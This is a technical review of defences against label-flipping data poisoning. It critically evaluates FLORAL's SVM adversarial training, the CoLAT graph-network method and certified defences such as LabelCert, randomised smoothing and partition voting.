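FLORAL beats the plain SVM in eight of the nine settings but has the highest accuracy in only three. Its worst result is under alfa with 10% wrong labels, where LS-SVM is 5.2 points ahead and Curie, LN-SVM and K-LID are also slightly better. Under LFA at 5%, no defence improves on the plain SVM.

Picking the best rival after seeing the results is unfair to FLORAL, though, because a defender has to choose a method before knowing the attack. Averaged over the nine settings, FLORAL's final accuracy is 0.902, compared with 0.884 for LS-SVM, the next best, and 0.871 for the plain SVM. The results therefore support the claim that FLORAL is consistent better than the claim that it is superior against each attack.

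FLORAL looks stronger when judged by peak rather than final accuracy, particularly under alfa-tilt. With 25% of labels poisoned, its accuracy peaks at 0.893 and ends at 0.824. A defender who stopped at the peak round would gain about seven points, but the algorithm has no way to identify that round.

On MNIST, Bal and colleagues tested only the alfa-tilt attack, and FLORAL has the highest final accuracy at all three poison levels. At 25%, its final accuracy is 0.788, against 0.754 for NN-PGD, 0.713 for the plain SVM and 0.526 for LS-SVM, which is barely better than guessing. NN-PGD has the highest peak accuracy at that level, 0.824 against 0.811 for FLORAL.

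With 25% of Moon's labels flipped, the flips farthest from a linear boundary reduce the plain SVM's accuracy to 0.717, slightly below its accuracy under alfa-tilt and well below its accuracy under alfa and LFA. At 5% and 10%, alfa and alfa-tilt do only slightly more damage than the distant flips. These results also seem to count against Bal and colleagues' view that flips far from the boundary aren't very harmful.

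The attacks on Moon may have been weak. With $\gamma = 1$, none of the four pushes the plain SVM's final error above 28.3%, even with 25% of labels flipped, whereas Xiao and colleagues raised the error to nearly 50% on real datasets with fewer flips. This comparison proves little, because the datasets differ and the short training may itself protect the SVM, but other attacks could hurt both the SVM and FLORAL more.

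All of these attacks rely on predictions of how an ordinary classifier would respond to the flips, rather than how FLORAL would. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL's performance may vary under other attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence could run the FLORAL loop on candidate flips and keep the most harmful set.

### How the methods were tuned

FLORAL works best with a small flip count $k$ on clean data and a large one under heavy poisoning. For the main Moon results, Bal and colleagues report the best-performing setting at each poison level, so the table's accuracies of 0.966 on clean data and 0.768 at 25% poison probably come from different values of $k$. A defender who has to choose one value might not get both. This weakens the claim that FLORAL gains robustness without losing clean accuracy.

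Choosing the best of several settings also inflates the result. If five settings were equally good and their measured averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest would exceed the true value by about 1.2 points on average. This could explain FLORAL's lead over K-LID on Moon at 5%, but not its leads at 15% or 25%. Choosing the setting on a separate validation set with correct labels would avoid the inflation, but Bal and colleagues don't describe one for Moon.

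Bal and colleagues gave the rival methods a different kind of help by matching the noise rate of LN-SVM, the confidence level of Curie and the relabelling threshold of LS-SVM to the true share of wrong labels, which a defender wouldn't know. Dey and Islam make the same complaint about SPECTRE, a backdoor defence that uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how much data to delete.

Bal and colleagues say that this puts the rivals in their strongest configurations, but the true poison level need not be the best setting. The problem is clearest on clean data, where LN-SVM with a noise rate of zero would be identical to the plain SVM. On clean Moon, LN-SVM gets 0.940 and the plain SVM gets 0.968, so LN-SVM must have run with a positive noise rate. The lowest rate that Bal and colleagues list is 5%. The comparison on clean data therefore penalises LN-SVM for a noise rate that doesn't match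 the data.

LS-SVM's accuracy of 0.881 on clean Moon is even odder. Relabelling happens before SVM training and doesn't depend on the kernel width. With the other two kernels, LS-SVM's final accuracy on clean data equals the plain SVM's, at 0.952 and 0.964. A drop of almost nine points at $\gamma = 1$ alone therefore suggests a different threshold or a mistake in those runs. This matters because LS-SVM does slightly better than FLORAL under the strongest LFA attack, and Bal and colleagues cite its poor performance on clean data as the reason to prefer FLORAL.

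A few other numbers are inconsistent. At 40% poison on IMDB, the plain SVM has a reported peak accuracy of 0.8574 and a final accuracy of 0.8584, but a peak can't be lower than the final value. For LFA, the table gives $C = 10$, while the caption of the matching plot gives $C = 1$.

### The comparison with randomised smoothing

Bal and colleagues also compare FLORAL with randomised smoothing, a defence that can certify individual predictions. On MNIST with 25% wrong labels, FLORAL's accuracy is 0.830 and the best smoothed classifier's is 0.706. On Moon with 25% wrong labels, the figures are 0.776 and 0.520.

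The Moon numbers are hard to interpret. The comparison seems to use FLORAL's peak accuracy on Moon but its final accuracy on MNIST. On Moon, its accuracies of 0.963, 0.954 and 0.776 at the three poison levels exactly match its peak accuracies under alfa, and differ from both its peak and final accuracies in the main Moon results. On MNIST, its accuracies equal its final accuracies from the main experiment. Bal and colleagues don't specify which attack the smoothed classifier faced on Moon. If it wasn't alfa, the two methods trained on different poisoned labels.

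The smoothed classifier also gets only 0.557 on clean Moon. Bal and colleagues attribute its weakness to being linear, but a straight line can usually separate most of two interlocking crescents, so poorly chosen settings seem at least as likely a cause. Another rival in the comparison, which filters the training data by clustering, reaches at most 0.692 on clean MNIST, where a plain SVM gets 0.992. Because both methods do poorly even without an attack, their results are weak evidence of how FLORAL compares with working versions of them.

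### Missing comparisons

The experiments suggest that flipping labels during training can help, but they don't show that the choice of labels matters. Showing that would require a run in which the simulated adversary flips $k$ labels at random from the whole training set, which Bal and colleagues don't report. If random flips did as well, FLORAL would work mainly as a regulariser, like the random relabelling of Xie and colleagues. Bal and colleagues also don't report a run with the zero-sum adversary, which flips the labels of the most confidently classified points. That run would directly test whether dual variables are a better guide than the hinge loss to which labels to flip.

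The experiments also omit a plain SVM with a much smaller $C$, which would limit each point's weight without an adversary and need only one training run instead of a search over flip counts. The Moon experiments use only $C = 10$ and $C = 100$, and they change the kernel width along with $C$, so they don't show how much ordinary regularisation could help.

Other kinds of classifier might also need less protection. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped MNIST labels at random, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy without any defence, while their linear SVM lost about five. The forest might do worse if an attacker chose the flips, but it would be a natural baseline that takes little compute.

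No independent replication of FLORAL's results seems to exist as of December 2026. Bissessur and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with FLORAL's, test a new method for graphs instead of repeating the SVM experiments. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite FLORAL among empirical defences that often rely on heuristics, but their own work is on certificates. Replicating the Moon results would take little work or compute, since the code is public and the gradients for a full run need only about 125 million multiplications.

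## Extensions to several classes, neural networks and graphs

All of FLORAL's experiments involve two classes and an SVM. Bal and colleagues also describe a version for more classes and a way to attach FLORAL to a neural network. Bissessur and colleagues extend the idea to graphs with CoLAT (Contrastive Label-flipping for Adversarial Training). CoLAT still alternates between flipping labels and updating the classifier, but it drops the SVM and the ranking by dual variables.

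### One SVM and one adversary per class

The multi-class version trains one SVM per class to separate that class from all the others, and gives each SVM its own simulated adversary. A round works like this:

1. For each class $m$, the adversary lists the $B_m$ points with the largest dual variables in that class's SVM.
2. The algorithm pools the lists, picks $k$ points at random and draws a new label for each from a preset distribution $q$.
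3. Every SVM takes one projected gradient step on the same altered labels, which it reads as "this class" or "not this class".

With two classes, the two SVMs have identical dual variables and decision functions of opposite sign, so the procedure reduces to ordinary FLORAL. Bal and colleagues report no experiments with more than two classes.

With two classes, flipping a poisoned label always restores the true one, but with more classes the replacement can also be wrong. Suppose a photo of a cat is labelled "dog", there are ten classes, and $q$ is uniform over the other nine. A flip restores "cat" one time in nine. If it produces "horse" instead, the photo is now correctly labelled as a non-dog for the dog SVM, but wrongly labelled as a horse for the horse SVM and still wrongly labelled as a non-cat for the cat SVM. Two of the ten SVMs have a wrong label for it, as before. Flipping a clean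 label always creates two such errors, so implicit sanitisation should be weaker here than with two classes. A distribution $q$ that favours easily confused classes might do better, but Bal and colleagues don't say how to choose it.

Pooling also lowers each candidate's chance of being flipped. Ten lists of $2k$ points with no overlap make $20k$ candidates, so the chance falls from one in two to one in twenty. In the SVM for its own class, a candidate's average contribution to other points' gradients is then 90% of its usual value instead of zero.

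### A FLORAL head on a neural network

FLORAL can also replace a network's last layer by training on the network's embeddings. It was used this way on IMDB, where a plain SVM on the same embeddings did nearly as well. Bal and colleagues also attach FLORAL to a small network on Moon and MNIST. They report higher accuracy under poisoning than for the network alone, but they don't compare it with a plain SVM on the same embeddings.

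Bal and colleagues state that their theoretical analysis remains valid in this setting. If the analysis is correct, it does apply to the head, because it takes the Gram matrix as given, regardless of where the inputs came from. But it doesn't cover the network. A network trained on poisoned labels may have moved a mislabelled input's embedding close to those of the wrong class. The label then matches its neighbours' labels, so the input's dual variable may stay small and the simulated adversary may rarely flip the label. FLORAL can't move the embedding back, since it adjusts only the dual variables. For the same reason, it's hard to see how the head could produce the "more robust feature representations" they describe. Retraining the network between rounds could change the embeddings, but it would also change the Gram matrix, which the theorem requires to be fixed.

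Older evidence suggests that protecting the embeddings can matter more than protecting the head. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adversarially trained whole networks against poisoned inputs. Their attacker slightly alters some training images, but not their labels, to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. In each batch, the defence picks some images as stand-ins for the chosen test image, alters the others with a few steps of a known poisoning attack, and trains on all of them with their original labels.

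In one test, the learner retrained only the last layer on poisoned data. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% over 20 trials, while validation accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%. When Geiping and colleagues used the defence for the network but not for the last layer, the attack succeeded 20% of the time, so most of the protection came from the embeddings. Flipped labels may behave differently because they act directly on the last layer.

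### How CoLAT chooses which labels to change

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Labels are often scarce. Cora ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers in seven classes, has only 140 training labels, so an attacker who can change 5% of them can flip seven. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski tried every possible flip on a tiny version of this graph in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (2024) and found that a single flip could lower accuracy from 81% to 64%. Earlier work on adversarial training for graph networks, such as *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023), dealt with changed edges rather than changed labels.

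CoLAT trains a classifier and a separate detector, which is a second graph network that gives each node $i$ an embedding $z_i$ of length 1. The detector's loss is the average over all edges of

$$e_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - z_i^\top z_j & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have the same label},\\ \max(0,\; z_i^\top z_j - \gamma) & \text{if their labels differ},\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is now a margin between 0 and 1, not the kernel width. This pulls neighbours with the same label together and pushes the others apart. Each round has four steps:

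1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update the detector on the same labels.
3. Score each labelled node by the average of $e_{ij}$ over its neighbours $j$.
4. Give each of the $k$ highest-scoring nodes the label that maximises the classifier's loss, excluding its current label.

For example, take $\gamma = 0.5$ and a node whose embedding has an inner product of 0.9 with each neighbour's. If all the labels agree, the node and each of its edges score 0.1. If the node's label disagrees with all of its neighbours', they score 0.4. A correctly labelled neighbour scores only 0.16 if just one of its five edges joins disagreeing labels. The score works because a graph network builds embeddings from shared neighbourhoods and can't easily separate a node from the nodes around it. But a detector flexible enough to fit every wrong label would bring all the scores to zero.

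The formula needs a label at both ends of an edge, but most nodes are unlabeled. If Cora ML's 140 training nodes are spread evenly, only about 23 of its 9,386 edges join two of them. CoLAT presumably uses predicted labels for the other nodes, but Bissessur and colleagues don't explain this.

### Suspicious labels instead of influential ones

A correct label near the boundary can have a large dual variable. CoLAT's score instead measures how badly a label fits its surroundings, whether or not the classifier relies on it. Bissessur and colleagues keep the detector separate from the classifier because the classifier's loss is also high for difficult but correctly labelled nodes, and because a ranking by that loss would change with every update. The two rules probably agree most early in FLORAL's training, when isolated wrong labels gain weight fastest.

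Like LS-SVM, CoLAT picks out labels that disagree with their neighbours, but it replaces them with the label that maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is the one the classifier gives the lowest probability, rather than with the neighbours' label. If the classifier has correctly recognised the subject of a mislabelled paper, this rule assigns a different wrong subject. With more than two classes, it restores the true label only if the classifier rates the true class below every other alternative.

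Even so, CoLAT restored some labels in practice. In one run on Cora ML with 28 poisoned labels, it restored 10, changed 7 to another wrong class and flipped 13 clean ones. That left 31 wrong labels instead of 28, yet test accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. The 10 restorations are surprising given the rule, but they may occur because flips accumulate: CoLAT starts each round from the previous round's labels, whereas FLORAL returns to the received ones. A node whose label changes repeatedly can receive its true label in one of those rounds. The 30 changes also exceed the largest flip budget in the experiments, 10% of the labelled nodes (28 even if validation nodes are included).

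In another run, accuracy rose by 10 points even though CoLAT restored no poisoned labels. At least part of the gain must therefore come from training on changing labels rather than cleaner ones.

### Accuracy on graphs where neighbours agree

Bissessur and colleagues take their main attacks and test procedure from Lingam and colleagues. The attacks replace the network with a linear or kernel model whose predictions are linear in the training labels, so the effects of flips add up and the best set of flips is much easier to find than against an SVM. The NTK attack swaps labels between only two classes, while SMulti can use all classes. Lingam and colleagues found that restricting an attack to two classes can make it stronger, and proved that random flips within two classes lower accuracy more than unrestricted random flips. They also poison the validation labels, since a defender with clean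 validation labels could train on those.

The rival defences are CP, which adds community labels as extra supervision, and three methods for random label noise (PIGNN, RTGNN and CRGNN). The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs, with the best rival picked separately for each row.

| Graph and attack | Wrong labels | No defence | Best rival | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, none | 0% | 0.827 | PIGNN, 0.824 | 0.838 |
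| Cora ML, NTK | 10% | 0.647 | PIGNN, 0.673 | 0.777 |
| Cora ML, NTK | 30% | 0.463 | CP, 0.466 | 0.534 |
| Cora ML, SMulti | 10% | 0.667 | PIGNN, 0.745 | 0.788 |
| Cora ML, SMulti | 30% | 0.356 | PIGNN, 0.489 | 0.674 |
| Citeseer, NTK | 20% | 0.368 | PIGNN, 0.382 | 0.667 |
| Citeseer, SMulti | 20% | 0.617 | PIGNN, 0.698 | 0.620 |
| PubMed, NTK | 30% | 0.352 | PIGNN, 0.457 | 0.764 |
| PubMed, SMulti | 10% | 0.743 | PIGNN, 0.798 | 0.784 |

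CoLAT has the highest accuracy in 21 of the 24 poisoned settings on these three citation graphs, and PIGNN leads in the other three. Standard deviations are often between 1 and 5 points, so the narrow leads mean little, but a 30-point gap on PubMed is far larger. CoLAT's gains are also much larger than FLORAL's on Moon or IMDB, but graph networks with so few labels lose far more accuracy without a defence, so the comparison is only rough.

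On OGBN-ArXiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, CoLAT raised accuracy from 0.474 to 0.618 under NTK with 30% wrong labels. Under SMulti with the same share of wrong labels, accuracy rose only from 0.207 to 0.249, and with 5% or 10% wrong labels CoLAT made little difference. The attacks don't scale to a graph of this size, so Bissessur and colleagues ran them on separate pieces of the graph, which may have weakened them. Training with the defence is fast, taking 7.7 seconds on a graph of 34,493 authors, compared with 4.2 seconds without it.

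### Which parts of CoLAT matter

The ablations on Cora ML test the selection rule more directly than anything in the FLORAL experiments. When Bissessur and colleagues chose nodes by the classifier's loss instead of the detector's score, accuracy under NTK with 30% wrong labels rose by only 0.4 points over no defence. They give the full method's gain in this setting as 13 points, but their main results show a gain of 7 points at 30% and 13 at 20%. Either way, flipping labels isn't enough unless the nodes are chosen well.

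Another run flipped the labels of the nodes that fit their neighbours best, and the results were usually worse than with no defence. This is a weak test because it compares the rule with its exact opposite. A run that flipped the labels of randomly chosen nodes would be more informative, but there isn't one, as with FLORAL.

Repeated flipping also seems to help. With 20% wrong labels under SMulti, using the detector once to change suspicious labels before training gained about 8 points, while the full loop gained 26. The gap was smaller under LafAK, an older attack that swaps labels between two classes, where the one-off version gained 4.9 points and the full loop 8.6. Early stopping can itself protect a network from wrong labels, but the one-off version used it too, as CoLAT does, so it doesn't account for most of the gain under SMulti.

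### Graphs where neighbours differ

CoLAT's score assumes homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. Measured homophily is between 0.74 and 0.81 on Cora ML, Citeseer and PubMed, but only 0.22 on Actor, a graph that links actors who appear together. A node's correct label in Actor therefore usually differs from the labels of most of its neighbours.

CoLAT does slightly worse than no defence on clean Actor data (0.278 against 0.294) and at the NTK poison levels of 5%, 10% and 20%. Under SMulti it does better, with 0.244 against 0.200 at 10% and 0.144 against 0.108 at 30%. But Actor has five classes, so uniform random guessing would get 0.200, and CoLAT is still below that at 30%. When Bissessur and colleagues instead chose nodes with an ordinary network that ignores the graph, they got 0.251 and 0.162 in the same two SMulti settings, so the contrastive detector seems to add nothing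 here.

CoLAT does even worse on Amazon-ratings, another graph where neighbours often differ, lowering clean accuracy from 0.441 to 0.389. Bissessur and colleagues say that CoLAT outperforms undefended training at high poison levels. This holds for NTK from 30% upwards, but under SMulti CoLAT is worse at 30%, 40% and 50%. They suggest comparing all nodes with the same label instead of only linked ones, but note that this would largely remove the role of the graph.

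### Attackers who know the scoring rule

Bissessur and colleagues don't test attacks designed against CoLAT. They acknowledge that an attacker could target the detector, but argue that a strong attack would take a lot of computation because it must account for the whole training loop. A cruder attack might take much less. If an attacker gives a group of linked nodes the same wrong label, the edges inside the group join matching labels and lower the nodes' scores. This would be difficult on Cora ML, where few labelled nodes are linked, but easier on OGBN-ArXiv, where more than half the nodes have training labels. CoLAT has no convergence theorem. It also gives no bound on what such an attacker could achieve, unlike the certificates that exist for some graph networks.

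## Guarantees against flipped labels: certificates and limits

FLORAL's accuracy figures come from a handful of attacks, whereas a certificate covers every attack up to a stated size. For a given learning method, training set and test input $t$, the certified radius is the largest $r$ such that changing any $r$ training labels and retraining leaves the prediction at $t$ the same. A certificate is a proven lower bound on this radius, and an exact certificate gives the radius itself.

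A defender can use a certificate without having seen the clean labels. Suppose the certified radius at $t$, computed from the received labels, is 10, and the real attacker changed at most 10 labels. The clean labels are then within 10 flips of the received ones, so training on the clean labels would have given the same prediction at $t$, although that prediction can still be wrong.

Training against a simulated adversary gives no such number. With 500 training points, there are about 255 billion ways to flip five labels. A FLORAL run of 500 rounds tries at most 500 of them, and it takes one gradient step on each instead of retraining. The convergence theorem doesn't give the number either, because it only covers where the dual variables settle, not what the classifier predicts.

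### Attacks built for the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five filters that remove suspicious training points before the learner trains a linear SVM. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but three adaptive attacks they designed did. Adding 3% poisoned points raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

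One of the filters removes points that are far from their nearest neighbours. An attacker can defeat it by placing the poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours. Other filters measure the distance to the average of a class, which a few poisoned points barely move. Against these filters, the attacker treats the filter as a constraint and looks for the most harmful points that satisfy it. These attackers insert their own points, which gives them more power than flipping labels would, so the error figures don't carry over to FLORAL. Koh and colleagues warn that stronger regularisation can make an SVM more vulnerable, even though it limits the influence of each point. This warning is relevant to FLORAL, which may work mainly as a regulariser.

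Mohgaonkar and colleagues group FLORAL with data filtering and write that such defences often rely on heuristics and have failed under adaptive attacks. The point about heuristics is fair to FLORAL, since nobody has proved that flipping the labels of points with large dual variables protects against other flips. But none of the three papers they cite for the failures includes an attack on FLORAL or any other method that trains on flipped labels. One is the work on filters just described, and the other two, by Carlini and Wagner (2017) and by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), deal with inputs altered at test time.

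### An adaptive test of FLORAL

To test FLORAL properly, an attacker would run the whole training loop on each candidate set of flips, using the learner's kernel, $C$, step sizes, $k$ and $B$. The attacker would then measure the resulting classifier's error on correctly labelled data kept separate from the final test set. Because the attacker can't predict the learner's random draws, they should average the error over several runs per candidate.

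This is feasible on Moon. A greedy search like LFA, choosing 25 flips among 500 points, tries 12,200 candidates. With five runs each, the gradients take about $8\times10^{12}$ multiplications, probably a few hours on an ordinary computer. On IMDB, a single run for each candidate for just the first flip would take $8\times10^{15}$ multiplications, so an attacker would need a shortcut, such as searching on a small sample of the reviews.

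The search could sensibly start with tight groups of flipped labels, since the simulated adversary is likely to miss them. The plain SVM should have its own equally thorough search, or the comparison would favour whichever method the attacker had studied less.

If the search failed, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a better search might succeed. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Both are useful, and the work on randomised smoothing below reports both for its own defence.

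### LabelCert: an exact answer for small datasets

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, gave the first certificate for kernel SVMs against flipped labels. Their method, LabelCert, works with an SVM that has no constant $b$, so the constraint $y^\top\lambda = 0$ disappears. Let $s$ be the sign of the current prediction at $t$. LabelCert solves

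$$\min_{\tilde y,\,\lambda}\; s\sum_i \tilde y_i\lambda_i K_{ti} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y_i \ne y_i \text{ for at most } r \text{ points},\quad \lambda \text{ optimal for } \tilde y.$$

If the minimum is positive, no set of $r$ flips can change the prediction.

This is the attacker's nested problem again, with SVM training inside a search over labels. LabelCert turns it into a mixed-integer linear programme in three steps:

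1. Replace "$\lambda$ optimal for $\tilde y$" with the SVM's optimality conditions. Training is a convex problem, so these hold exactly when $\lambda$ is optimal.
2. Replace each product $\lambda_i\tilde y_i$ with a new variable $v_i$, and require $-\lambda_i \le v_i \le \lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i - C(1-\tilde y_i) \le v_i \le C(1+\tilde y_i) - \lambda_i$. If $\tilde y_i = 1$, these inequalities leave only $v_i = \lambda_i$. If $\tilde y_i = -1$, they leave only $v_i = -\lambda_i$. The same trick removes the remaining products.
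3. Some optimality conditions require one of two quantities to be zero. Add a yes-or-no variable to choose which.

No step uses an approximation, so the answer is exact. But the programme has three binary variables per labelled point, and solving it is NP-hard. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred training points.

The experiments are smaller still, with only 20 labelled papers in a two-class version of the Cora ML citation graph, so a budget of 5% is a single flip. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under every allowed attack. Against one flip, it was 79.1% for the most robust graph network, 52.8% for another, and 22.7% for a network that ignores the graph. Against four flips, LabelCert could not certify any prediction by any of the graph networks.

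Those figures are for an attacker who can choose different labels to flip for each test point. A real attacker poisons the data once, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also compute a collective certificate, which counts how many test predictions are guaranteed to stay the same under any single set of flips. With four flips, this was more than 40% of predictions for each of the graph networks they plotted. The collective certificate is closer to FLORAL's robust accuracy, although it counts unchanged predictions that are wrong as well as those that are correct.

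The neural tangent kernel connects SVMs to neural networks. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over random initialisations. In the limit of infinite width, training a network on the hinge loss with a penalty on its last layer is equivalent to training an SVM with this kernel, so a certificate for the SVM also holds for the network. At finite width $w$, the outputs of the network and the SVM differ by order $\ln w/\sqrt w$ with high probability, so the certificate is only approximate.

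LabelCert could certify a plain SVM with FLORAL's kernel on a small dataset if the SVM had no bias term $b$. It can't certify FLORAL itself, because Step 1 requires $\lambda$ to be the optimum of a known convex problem, while FLORAL stops after a fixed number of steps on changing labels.

Gupta and colleagues use a method for linear classifiers that takes less computation. They split the training set into parts, find the fewest flips needed within each part, and add these numbers to get a lower bound on the flips needed overall. The bound doesn't depend on the training procedure, but it assumes that the classifier fits every altered label, which a soft-margin SVM need not do. On their handwritten digits, the lower bound averaged 0.03 flips and the upper bound 10.8, so the lower bound is almost uninformative in that case.

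### ScaLabelCert: sorting instead of searching

Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove the hard part of LabelCert by choosing $C$ so small that retraining changes nothing. Their condition, which came up earlier as an extreme case for FLORAL's ranking, is that $\sum_j |K_{ij}| \le 1/C$ for every training point $i$. The proof is short. The dual's gradient for point $i$ is

$$\tilde y_i\sum_j \tilde y_j\lambda_j K_{ij} - 1 \;\le\; C\sum_j |K_{ij}| - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

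Raising a dual variable therefore never makes the objective worse, whatever the labels are, so setting $\lambda_i = C$ for every point is optimal. The prediction at $t$ is then the sign of $\sum_i \tilde y_i K_{ti}$.

Let $a_i = s\,y_i K_{ti}$ be the support that point $i$ gives to the current prediction, and let $S$ be the sum of all the $a_i$. Flipping label $i$ turns $a_i$ into $-a_i$ and lowers the total by $2a_i$, so the prediction changes once the flipped $a_i$ add up to more than $S/2$. The greedy attack, which flips the labels with the largest $a_i$ first, needs the fewest flips because no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

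Take six training points, the RBF kernel and $C = 1/6$, which meets the condition. Suppose the contributions at some test point are

$$0.9,\quad 0.6,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.3,\quad -0.2,\quad -0.1,$$

which add up to 2.0. Flipping the first label leaves a total of 0.2, and the prediction stands. Flipping the second as well leaves $-1.0$. So two flips are necessary and sufficient, and the certified radius is 1. At another test point, nearer the boundary, the contributions might be 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, $-0.4$, $-0.3$ and $-0.1$. The total is only 0.3, one flip reverses it, and the certified radius is 0.

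Sorting is fast enough for this method, called ScaLabelCert, to handle the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It certifies some correct predictions there against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. When there are more than two classes, it repeats the sort for each rival class and takes the smallest result.

The learner can no longer choose which training points matter more. Every point's label gets the same weight, multiplied by the point's similarity to the test input, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the result as a weighted nearest-neighbour model. They report that accuracy stays competitive on CIFAR-10, but the inputs there are features from a network that had already learned from the images without labels, which makes the remaining task much easier. The values of $C$ in FLORAL's experiments are far too large for the condition to hold.

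### Voting over random flips

Randomised smoothing certifies a majority vote instead of a single classifier. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label independently with probability $q$, train a classifier on the result, and predict the class that most such classifiers would choose. Let $p$ be the winning class's share of the vote. If a real attacker changes a few labels first, the random flips largely drown out the difference, because the two distributions of noisy labels overlap. A class that wins by enough must therefore keep its majority. For two classes, it does so for any

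$$r \le \frac{\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\log\bigl(q/(1-q)\bigr)}$$

flips. With $q = 0.3$, a vote share of 0.99 certifies 4 flips and 0.9999 certifies 11. With $q = 0.1$, the same shares certify 0 and 2. More noise gives a larger radius for a given $p$, but it also makes the individual classifiers worse, which lowers $p$.

Certifying a large radius requires an extremely lopsided vote. To certify 100 flips with $q = 0.1$, the losing share has to be below about $10^{-153}$, which is too small to establish by sampling in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the vote to linear least-squares classifiers. Such a classifier's score at a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. A standard inequality then bounds $p$ directly, so the certificate holds with certainty and the learner has to train only once.

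FLORAL also flips labels at random, but a single run outputs only one classifier, so there is no vote. In principle, a learner could smooth FLORAL by adding random flips with $q = 0.3$ to the received labels, running FLORAL, and repeating this 10,000 times. If every run agreed on a test point, the formula above would certify that prediction against about 8 flips with 99.9% confidence.

The least-squares version does better. The Dogfish dataset has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Against an undefended network, an attacker with 23 flips could change the prediction for more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. The loss of accuracy from smoothing was clearer on handwritten 1s and 7s, where accuracy without any attack was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

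### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets a certificate by counting votes. It splits the training set into many parts based only on the inputs, and trains one classifier per part. Each classifier can use all the inputs but only the labels in its own part. The final prediction is the class with the most votes.

A flipped label affects one part, so it can change at most one vote. Changing a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the certified radius is half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. If 700 classifiers vote for "cat" and 300 for "dog", about 200 flips can't change the outcome. The guarantee holds for any deterministic classifier, including a deep network.

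| Method | Dataset | Flips certified for half the test images | Share of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Dogfish | over 90 | over 5% |
| Smoothing | MNIST, ten digits | under 200 | under 0.33% |
| Partition voting | MNIST, ten digits | over 600 | 1.0% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 175 | 0.35% |
| Partition voting | CIFAR-10 | over 300 | 0.6% |

Without an attack, partition voting's accuracy on MNIST also stays above 93%, while the smoothed classifier's stays below 60%. A linear classifier on simple features is probably too weak to distinguish ten digits.

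Bal and colleagues poison between 5% and 40% of the labels, far more than most of these certificates cover. But the certificates apply to a stronger attacker, who can choose a different set of flips for each test image. Certified accuracy therefore isn't directly comparable with the accuracy Bal and colleagues measured, and a low certified figure at 5% wouldn't mean that a single set of flips could do that much damage.

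Partition voting's weakness is that each classifier trains on few labels. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves 50 labels for each classifier. Using fewer parts gives better classifiers but fewer votes, and with $N$ parts the radius can never exceed $N/2$.

EnsembleCert, also by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, improves the count by working out how many flips it takes to change each vote. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the current winner, so an attacker has to change four votes. If a single flip could change any one vote, the certified radius would be 3. If every vote for the winner takes at least 20 flips to change, the attacker needs at least 80, and the radius is 79. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move votes to a third class. Finding the combination of changes that takes the fewest flips is then a knapsack problem, which EnsembleCert solves in polynomial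 time.

In its best case on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. All of these ensembles use the same heavily regularised type of classifier. Levine and Feizi had already certified over 300 flips on CIFAR-10 and over 600 on MNIST with other classifiers. Their figures hold for half of all test images, which is a stricter measure than EnsembleCert's medians, which cover only the images that the ensemble classifies correctly. EnsembleCert therefore shows that heavy partitioning can reduce certified robustness, but not that its ensembles are the most robust available.

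In several experiments, a single classifier trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type. On handwritten 1s and 7s, one kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% when its best ensemble had reached zero.

### When two clean datasets look the same

No learner can guarantee fewer than $k$ errors against $k$ flipped labels if two plausible clean labellings of the same inputs differ on $2k$ points. An attacker can change $k$ of those labels in the first labelling to match the second, or change the other $k$ in the second to match the first. Both attacks produce the same labelling, so the learner can't tell which of the two original labellings was clean. At each disputed point, its classifier agrees with exactly one of the two. Its errors on these points under the two labellings therefore add up to $2k$, so it makes at least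 $k$ errors under one of them. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected errors still add up to $2k$.

In the four-point example, suppose the received labels are $-$, $-$, $-$, $+$. The clean labels could have been $-$, $-$, $+$, $+$, with the label at 1 flipped, or all negative, with the label at 2 flipped. Any classifier misclassifies at least one of these two points in at least one case. A threshold between 1 and 2, which fits the received labels perfectly, misclassifies one of them in each case.

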